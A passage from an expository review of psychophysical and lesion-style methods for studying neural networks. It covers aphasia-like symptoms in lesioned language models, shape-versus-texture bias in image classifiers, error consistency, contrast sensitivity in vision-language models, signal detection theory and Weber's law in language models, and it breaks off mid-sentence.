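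The model's symptoms are closer to Broca's aphasia than to Wernicke's because it drops slightly more function words than it produces unclear sentences. A researcher who has to choose between the two diagnoses will therefore choose Broca's. But that diagnosis alone does not show that repetition accounts for 91% of the model's symptoms and only 15% of those in Broca's aphasia.

The symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. Speech-language pathologists had scored 306 human texts and 255 model texts for an earlier check of the battery. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the model texts. Fifty human texts and no model texts fitted the template of a classic syndrome.

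Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and that not every damaged language system would produce them. Their results count against the claim that lesioned models generally reproduce human syndromes. They are weaker evidence about where the syndromes come from, because a stroke often destroys related functions together, while zeroing a whole weight matrix may damage many unrelated functions a little. Lesioning the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified, then scoring the model with the same battery, would be a closer comparison.

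### What symptoms add to a benchmark score

A symptom profile separates failures that a benchmark score counts alike, such as making a grammatical mistake, changing the subject or repeating one word until the model runs out of space. Separating them can suggest what to test next. In Han and colleagues' experiments, reading the outputs showed that some models reached wrong conclusions in good sentences, so a general loss of language is an unlikely explanation of their errors.

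This extra detail depends on a reliable scorer. Roll and colleagues had a second model, Gemma 4, score 300 of the outputs for ten symptoms, and it agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the judgements. But most symptoms are rare, so two scorers who mostly answer "absent" will often agree by chance. On kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma 4 scored 0.46 and a Qwen model scored 0.03. Simple measurements such as answer length and word variety also distinguished attention from feed-forward lesions, so the overall difference does not depend on Gemini, but the rates of individual symptoms might.

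Some symptoms also depend on how the program chooses words. In the main experiment, it always took the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues sampled tokens at random and penalised repetition, the loops after gate lesions in one Gemma model disappeared. We therefore can't infer from the loops that the gate normally prevents repetition.

Even a reliable profile of symptoms cannot show what a matrix normally does. In the feed-forward formula, setting every entry of G, U or D to zero makes m(x) zero, because f(0) is 0 in these models. Zeroing any one of the three matrices must therefore cause the same symptoms, although the matrices do different things. Roll and colleagues got the same scores on every measure they reported whether they zeroed the gate matrices or the up matrices in half of Gemma's layers.

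The same applies within attention. Zeroing either the query or the key matrix makes a head give equal weight to every token it can attend to, and zeroing either the value or the output matrix removes the attention layer's contribution. Roll and colleagues noticed that lesions within each pair had similar effects and related this to the pair's shared role. For complete lesions, the similarity follows from the arithmetic. To find out what the gate does that the up matrix doesn't, a researcher would have to record the activations each produces in the intact model.

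## Texture against shape: a psychophysical test of image classifiers

Psychophysics leaves the network intact and changes only the stimuli. The best-known psychophysical experiment on image classifiers tested whether they recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. Many researchers had assumed that they use shape. Kriegeskorte's 2015 review, for instance, described high-level units as learning the shapes that occur in natural images. Others, however, had found that a network restricted to image patches too small to contain an object's outline could still name many of the objects in ImageNet.

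### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one photograph with the local patterns of another. For example, they combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to make a picture of a cat's outline filled with grey wrinkles. ResNet-50 gave this picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and the next two most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

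The full set covered 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so they used a photograph of many bottles side by side as bottle texture. They replaced misclassified photographs until all four of their ImageNet classifiers named every one correctly. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total.

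Ten people classified all 1,280 images. On each trial they saw the image for 200 milliseconds and a mask of visual noise for another 200, then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only 200 fits the total trial length in its appendix.) The mask leaves less time for later visual areas to send signals back to earlier ones. A feedforward network has no such feedback, so the mask makes the comparison fairer. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer.

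The shape bias is the proportion of shape choices among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9% for classifying by shape rather than texture, AlexNet 42.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, scored 31.2%, so a network can contain curve detectors and still usually classify images by texture.

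The score excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, because they present no conflict, and every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose one network's answers match the shape in 60 images out of 100, the texture in 20 and neither in 20, while another's match the shape in 6, the texture in 2 and neither in 92. Both networks have a shape bias of 75%, although the second has hardly recognised anything. A shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of trials it is based on.

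In control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues gave other participants different instructions. People told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the earlier participants had, and people told to ignore the shape still often chose the shape. People's preference for shape was therefore not just a result of how they interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

### Training on stylised images

To find out whether the networks' preference for texture came from their design or their training images, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most outlines but made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the convolutional design doesn't force a network to prefer texture.

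To check that the repainting had removed the useful local cues, they also trained a version of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields were at most 9 pixels wide. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones.

The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was also more accurate under noise, low contrast and most other distortions, though not under blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%. The paper's title attributes these benefits to the increased shape bias. The experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that the repainted images helped by making the training data more varied.

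### Larger models and models that take instructions

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on cue-conflict images and 16 other sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Vision transformers had a stronger shape bias than most convolutional networks, but no model relied on shape as much as people did. The best models were still at least as accurate as people on most of the 17 sets. Training on more images improved accuracy more than changing a model's design did.

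Five of the models were copies of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. Copies with more of this training had a stronger shape bias but were also more vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. A strong shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

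Vision-language models connect a vision network to a language model so users can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked such models which of the 16 categories best described each cue-conflict image. The models' shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Many of the models contained a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP alone had a shape bias of about 60%.

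Gavrikov and colleagues also moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, without much change in the proportion of answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Prompts that asked for texture were often more effective than prompts that asked for shape. The models in the study, which included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But researchers should still report the prompt they used, because the shape bias of a model that takes instructions depends partly on the prompt.

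### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation. They argue that style transfer copies colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, so an image with chair texture may contain recognisable parts of chairs. The texture also covers the background, which gives a network more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Participants chose their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

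In one of the 2018 control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left everything outside them white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker, as Burgert and colleagues' objection about the background predicts, although these images also had a sharper outline than the originals. The objection about the icons remains open, since even the participants who tried to ignore shape were choosing among silhouettes.

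Burgert and colleagues also distinguish the cue a network prefers when cues conflict from the cue it relies on in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives a category one point for a matching shape and two for a matching texture, then names the category with the most points. On every cue-conflict image, the texture category wins by two points to one, so the shape bias is 0%. But if an experimenter removes the texture from an ordinary photograph, the correct category still has one point and the others have none, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly. Shape and texture are redundant in ordinary photographs, just as duplicate units are redundant in a network, which hides their importance in single-unit ablations.

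To measure reliance on individual cues, Burgert and colleagues altered them one at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

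| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

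Comparing the columns is risky because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the network's score much more. The shuffle adds false edges where the pieces meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%. Taking the most probable category instead raised ResNet-50's score on the 6 by 6 shuffle from 28% to 36%.

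Comparing people and networks within a column is safer. People lost about 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, which fits the older claim that the network depends on texture more than people do. But the network lost more accuracy than people did from every alteration, so it may just be worse at classifying unfamiliar images in general.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. The 2018 study counted anything with similar statistics across a region, including a crowd of bottles. A network that detects bottle necks anywhere in an image would therefore seem biased towards texture in the 2018 test and reliant on local shape in the 2025 one. Both sets of results are compatible with a ResNet-50 that recognises objects largely from small patterns.

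The two studies also agree that the training images matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of image, smoothing the texture did the most harm to networks that classified satellite images, and removing colour substantially harmed most of those that classified medical images. Fields and residential areas differ in texture more than in outline, and doctors use colour to identify some diseases. The claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture is therefore too general, whichever test a researcher prefers.

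### Equal accuracy and different errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare mistakes image by image with a measure they call error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that Roll and colleagues used for their automatic scorers, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a proportion of trials equal to

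$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With c_obs as the proportion on which they actually agree, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For two observers who are each 80% correct, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of trials, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On 100 images, each of these observers makes 20 errors, but κ depends on how many of the errors fall on the same images:

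| Images both get wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, so it can't show whether the observers find the same images difficult. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high, because two observers who are each 95% correct agree on at least 90% of trials even if they never fail on the same image.

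On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired recurrent connections that scored highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to the primate visual system. Its κ with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, which means the two networks mostly failed on the same images despite their different designs.

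The 2021 comparison found some progress on five of the 17 image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. On these sets, more accurate models also made errors more like people's, and CLIP's errors were among the closest. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not make more humanlike errors. Training data seemed to affect the errors more than design did. On cue-conflict images, κ was 0.59 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on ImageNet, but only 0.27 between that ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images.

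*MAPS*, by Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), reports a closer link between accuracy and human-like errors. Across 11 networks, a network's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well its pattern of easy and difficult images matched people's. The researchers first trained the networks further on the task and compared patterns with a correlation instead of κ, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They suggest that accurate networks and people share an overall visual strategy.

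When Muzellec and colleagues removed the backgrounds from photographs, people still identified 93% of the objects, but the difficulty of each image correlated only 0.38 with its difficulty when intact. Changing the available information can therefore change which errors people make while accuracy stays high. Some of the low correlation may be statistical, because people made few errors, which left little variation to correlate.

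Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so calling a cat an elephant counts the same as calling it a clock. Geirhos and colleagues take a κ of zero to imply different strategies, which holds only if the errors are systematic. Two people who recognise every image in the same way but occasionally click the wrong icon by accident will have a κ near zero. A high κ also does not prove that two strategies are the same. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps.

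### From behaviour to mechanism

Written out, the argument that ResNet-50 and people recognise objects differently runs:

1. On cue-conflict images, people usually choose the shape and ResNet-50 usually chooses the texture.
2. This difference comes from how each recognises objects, not from the conditions of the test.
3. The cue that each chooses in a conflict is the one it mainly uses for ordinary photographs.
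4. ResNet-50 therefore recognises ordinary objects mainly by texture, and people mainly by shape.

The second step needs a fair test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that researchers too readily treat a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A person who sees an image for 200 milliseconds may fail to identify an object that would be obvious after a second. A classifier that must give one label cannot indicate that a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin.

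Gavrikov and colleagues found that the vision networks inside vision-language models represent both shape and texture, although a model's answer usually reflects only one of them. The decoders that Hayne and colleagues trained likewise showed that a layer can contain information that does not determine the output. ResNet-50's preference for texture is therefore weak evidence that it does not represent shape.

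Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, recommend matching the experimental conditions as closely as possible. They re-examined a reported difference in how abruptly people and networks stop recognising an object as less of it is shown. The original researchers had used people's answers to find the smallest recognisable images, then tested networks on those images. When Funke and colleagues ran the search separately for the network, the difference disappeared. They also warn against assuming that a network must solve a task the way a person would, or that a mechanism that can solve a task is the only one that could.

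The cue-conflict experiment met some of these standards. People and networks classified the same images into the same 16 categories, and people had 320 practice trials with ordinary photographs. But only people saw the icons. A researcher could repeat the experiment with written labels to test whether the icons matter, and could also confine the texture to the object.

Burgert and colleagues' distinction between preference and reliance casts doubt on the third step of the argument. The network with the point system satisfies the first two steps but still recognises every ordinary photograph when the texture is removed.

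Researchers also argue in the opposite direction, from similar behaviour to similar mechanisms. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, object to inferring that a network works like human vision because it predicts people's errors or brain activity well. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works by an entirely different mechanism. In most benchmarks the images vary in many ways at once, so a good score doesn't show which property of the images produced it.

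Bowers and colleagues would rather judge models by controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property to test a specific hypothesis. They point out that Brain-Score includes the 17 image sets from the 2021 comparison but averages over them. A network that matched people on noisy photographs and failed on silhouettes could get the same score as one with the opposite pattern, even though the original experiment was designed to tell them apart. Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision.

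*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with replies from other researchers. Golan and colleagues (2023) replied that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so one network's failure need not count against the others. DiCarlo and colleagues (2023) defended shared benchmarks and argued that a scientific account of vision needs models that can process any image. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), two of whom had worked on the cue-conflict experiment, thought that both the enthusiasm and the pessimism were excessive, and wanted models that explain as well as predict.

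These replies defend networks as models of people, but they don't show that a network that predicts human behaviour well shares a mechanism with people. To study how ResNet-50 itself classifies images, a researcher can go beyond behaviour by ablating the directions that carry texture in an intermediate layer, then repeating the test with ordinary and cue-conflict images. This would help show whether the network needs texture to classify images or only gives it more weight than shape.

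## Measuring thresholds for contrast and number

The cue-conflict experiments presented shape and texture at full strength and recorded which one a network followed. To measure a threshold, an experimenter varies the strength of a single property instead. Researchers have recently done this with visual contrast and the size of numbers, both long studied in human psychophysics.

### A contrast threshold from yes-or-no answers

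Contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern relative to its average brightness. Whether a person can see a faint pattern also depends on its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, define sensitivity as 1 divided by the contrast threshold. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency, and in people it peaks at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

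Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this curve for eight open vision-language models by asking them whether an image contained a pattern. Each image was 256 pixels wide and contained random noise, filtered to leave a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The contrast took 160 evenly spaced values from 0, a uniform grey, to 0.8. For each combination of frequency, contrast and prompt, the researchers showed a model ten different noise images and counted the yes answers. They then fitted a psychometric function called a Weibull curve to the proportions at each frequency:

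$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

P(c) is the probability of a yes at contrast c. The value of α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. Setting P(c) to 0.5 gives the threshold:

$$c_{50} = \alpha\,(\ln 2)^{1/\beta}$$

If α is 0.1 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.083, and the sensitivity is 1/0.083, or about 12. This curve predicts a yes on 22% of trials at a contrast of 0.05 and on 89% at 0.15.

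The table compares each model's average curve with a standard human curve. The correlation depends only on the shape of the curve, while the root mean square error also depends on its height.

| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
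| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model's sensitivity curve matched the human curve in both shape and height, and the two models with the most human-like shapes had the largest errors. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. The models' errors were similar, probably because most of their sensitivities are tiny compared with human ones, so the error mainly reflects the height of the human curve.

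The horizontal position of a model's curve depends on how many pixels count as one degree of visual angle. A model has no viewing distance, so the researchers had to choose this number and used 64. With 32, every frequency would halve and the models' curves would shift sideways relative to the human one, which would change the correlations.

The curves predicted some behaviour on ordinary photographs. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed certain frequencies from the images or added noise at them, keeping the total distortion the same whichever frequencies they changed. InternVL3 2B and 8B lost the most accuracy at naming objects when the changes were at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. This is evidence that the thresholds reflect something the models rely on, but it comes from two models of the same family, both with a clear peak in their curves.

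### Prompt wording

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 25 versions of the question. Ten replaced the word "pattern" with another noun, ten added an adjective such as "visible" or "discernible", and five changed the word order. The curves in the table are averages over all 25. The researchers summarised the effect of wording by how often different prompts led to the same answer, rather than by how far the threshold moved. The InternVL2.5 models changed their answers most, and LLaVA-1.5 was among the more stable.

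Agreement between prompts is a poor substitute for measuring the shift in the threshold. If a model answers yes to 20 prompts and no to five, 200 of the 300 possible pairs of prompts agree, or 67%. A model that answered yes to every image would score 100% despite having no threshold.

Some of the prompts also differ in meaning. For filtered noise, the answer to "Is there a noise on the image?" should be yes, but the answer to "Is there a motif on the image?" arguably should not. A model that answers them differently may be correctly distinguishing the two words. Averaging over such prompts gives a threshold for a mixture of tasks.

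### Sensitivity and willingness to answer yes

Even with a single prompt, a low threshold can mean that a model detects faint patterns well or that it answers yes readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. A yes to an image with a pattern is a hit, and a yes to an image without one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from trial to trial, and that the observer answers yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width with and without a pattern, then

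$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\big]$$

Here c is the criterion, not the contrast. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. As with face units, d′ is the distance between the two bell curves in units of their spread, but the calculation now uses the system's answers instead of a unit's activations.

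A model with 84% hits and 50% false alarms has a d′ of about 1, and so does a model with 50% hits and 16% false alarms. The two therefore distinguish patterned images from blank ones equally well, but the second model answers yes less readily. Its criterion is about +0.5, compared with about −0.5 for the first.

The criterion can greatly change a contrast threshold. In the invented example below, two models receive the same evidence, which averages 10 times the contrast and has a standard deviation of 1. One answers yes when the evidence exceeds 0.5 and the other when it exceeds 1.5.

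| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to a blank image | 31% | 7% |
| Yes at a contrast of 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| d′ at a contrast of 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast at which 50% of answers are yes | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 20 | 6.7 |

The contrast sensitivities differ by a factor of three, although the models are equally good at telling a pattern from a blank. The Weibull formula that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted cannot reveal such a difference, because it sets the probability of a yes at zero contrast to zero. Their stimuli did include uniform grey images, so one could use the false-alarm rate for each model and prompt to calculate d′.

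Prompt wording may well affect the criterion more than d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this pattern in a different task, where refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Changing the system prompt affected how readily the models refused more than how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. A measured criterion therefore describes a model with a particular prompt.

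Forced choice reduces this problem. The experimenter shows two images, only one of which has a pattern, and asks which one it is. Readiness to answer yes no longer matters, and under the same assumptions the proportion correct depends only on d′:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Φ is the inverse of z. At a contrast of 0.1, both models in the table would choose correctly on 76% of trials. Chance is now 50%, so experimenters usually set the threshold at about 75% correct. A model may still be biased toward whichever option comes first, so each pair should appear in both orders.

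### Where the variation between trials comes from

A model with frozen weights lacks a human observer's trial-to-trial noise, so the experimenter has to supply the variation. Which variation they choose affects the slope of the psychometric function.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues drew new noise images, so their curves partly reflect differences between noise samples. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a similar approach, in which networks had to recognise handwritten digits under added noise. The researchers adjusted the contrast until the networks' d′ matched values from an earlier experiment.

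A language model can also supply variation if the program samples its answers at random. Let g be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. When g is 1, the probability is 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. When g is 0, it is 50% at every temperature. For any one series of images, changing the temperature therefore makes the curve steeper or shallower without moving the 50% point. Experimenters can learn little about the model from the slope unless they have a reason for the temperature they chose.

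Longer answers complicate this. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature changes only the criterion when models answer factual questions. Three models answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, and Cacioli used the probability a model assigned to its answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion, but it also made this evidence better at separating correct from incorrect answers. Accuracy also fell, in one model from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. A higher temperature changes which answer the model produces, so the experimenter is no longer applying a different criterion to the same answers.

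### Bias and slope between a duck and a rabbit

A psychometric function can also describe the boundary between two categories. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to create animals partway between a duck and a rabbit. The generator received a weighted mixture of the vectors for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit", with a rabbit share m from 0.3 to 0.7. TheEXPERIMENT also varied the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the text. Nineteen people saw each of the 300 images for half a second and chose duck or rabbit.

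Hu and colleagues fitted the proportion of rabbit answers with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \lambda + \frac{1-2\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(m-m_{50})}}$$

The boundary m₅₀ is the mixture that people call a rabbit half the time. The bias is m₅₀ − 0.5, so a negative value means that the boundary mixture is less than half rabbit. The slope at the boundary is (1 − 2λ)β/4. The term λ allows for mistakes on easy images, since a person who sometimes presses the wrong key will never reach 100% even on those.

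They tested eight ImageNet classifiers on the same images. For each image, they averaged the probabilities of ImageNet's three rabbit and hare classes, did the same for its two duck classes, and rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. They then drew a random answer from these probabilities, and repeated the process to create 19 simulated participants per classifier. These are the results at a guidance scale of 7.5:

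| | Bias | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.020 | 6.37 |
| AlexNet | −0.082 | 7.23 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.081 | 7.92 |
| Vision transformer | −0.045 | 8.54 |

ResNet-50 switched to answering "rabbit" when the mixture was about 42% rabbit, while people switched at 48%. All eight classifiers had a stronger rabbit bias than people at every guidance scale. People were also less biased than the classifiers in a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, although the classifiers' biases were smaller than in the first experiment and AlexNet favoured elephants.

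The bias could come from the available labels rather than the classifiers' perception of the animals. The two duck classes are drake and red-breasted merganser, which leave out many birds that people would call ducks. Rescaling also hides uncertainty. A classifier that gives rabbit 0.2%, duck 0.1% and everything else 99.7% counts as 67% in favour of rabbit. Forced choice does not remove response bias here because the two answers name categories, so an observer who prefers to say "rabbit" will have a different boundary from one who doesn't.

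The slopes are harder to compare than the biases. A person's slope is affected by internal noise and lapses of attention, while a classifier's depends on the probabilities from which Hu and colleagues drew its answers. Making the classifier more confident would generally steepen its curve, even if its preferred category for every image stayed the same. The published slopes also need checking, because most lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals. The slope for people in the table above, for instance, falls outside its interval of 4.38 to 5.90.

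### Thresholds read from internal activations

Earlier studies of contrast used networks that could not answer questions in words, so the researchers had to choose a way to turn activations into a judgement. In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) froze 240 networks and trained a linear classifier on the activations of each to pick the higher-contrast photograph from a pair. They then showed each network two images and recorded whether its classifier picked the one containing a grating.

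The resulting curves for differences in brightness had the same inverted-U shape as human curves. Networks trained for simple visual tasks, such as removing noise from images, produced the closest matches, but networks trained to recognise objects also produced similar curves. These curves appeared in early layers of some networks and in middle or late layers of others.

The forced-choice design avoids bias from an observer's willingness to answer yes. But the thresholds measure the network and the added classifier together. The classifier learned to compare contrast, which the network may never have needed to do. It also learned from photographs, and their mix of frequencies could have influenced the curve. Looking at many layers also makes it easier to find a human-like curve in at least one.

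Other researchers measured how far a pattern moves the network's activations from those for a blank image, which does not require training a classifier. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues report that *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and that *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

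Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank patterns differently. Suppose that a blank image gives two units activations of (1, 0), pattern A gives (1.5, 0) and pattern B gives (1, 0.3). By Euclidean distance, A differs more from the blank than B does (0.5 against 0.3). By cosine similarity, A is identical to the blank because it points in the same direction, and only B differs from it. A trained classifier could distinguish both patterns from the blank.

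The choice of readout may partly explain why the studies disagree. Cai and colleagues tested 45 image encoders and found that some, such as DINOv2, resembled human vision in some ways, while others had little in common with it. The encoders tended to be less sensitive to low contrasts than people are, and their responses were irregular across frequencies.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues present their yes-or-no method as free of such assumptions. It needs no added classifier, but the prompt serves part of a classifier's function by determining which judgement the model makes. CLIP can't answer questions, so they tested it by comparing the image with two captions, such as "a flat image" and "an image with a pattern". CLIP's curve was higher and flatter than those of the models that answered in words. That might reflect a difference in vision or only the different way of getting an answer.

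### Weber's law in language models

Under Weber's law, two quantities must differ by a constant fraction, called the Weber fraction, for a person to notice the difference. One explanation is that the brain represents quantities on a logarithmic scale with equal noise everywhere. On such a scale, 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120, because the ratios are equal.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models represent numbers in this way and whether they compare numbers as people do. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

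Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences and recorded the residual-stream vector at each number. The distances D between the vectors for numbers n₁ and n₂ could then follow a linear or a logarithmic rule:

$$D = a + b\,|n_1-n_2| \qquad\text{or}\qquad D = a + b\,|\ln n_1-\ln n_2|$$

The numbers 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 510 under the linear rule, but 35 times as far apart as 500 and 510 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule fitted better in all 16 layers of the main analysis, which covered the upper half of each model. In Llama, the actual distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. A logarithmic rule also fitted better for durations and physical distances.

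Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between numbers. Digit count could also affect these distances, because numbers with more digits are written differently, but it explained only 8% to 15%. Other smooth compressed scales would produce correlations similar to those for the logarithmic scale. Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from the training text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones, but no experiment changed the training text to test this.

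Cacioli asked the models which of two differently written quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between the quantities, and its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25. However, the 95% confidence interval, from 0.04 to 0.36, is wider than that range. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did. A Qwen model that Cacioli added after registering the study had a Weber fraction of 0.18, but its confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53.

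Llama's Weber fraction resembles a person's more than its psychometric function does. For an observer with equal noise along a logarithmic scale, who is right 75% of the time when the quantities differ by a fraction w, accuracy at a ratio r is

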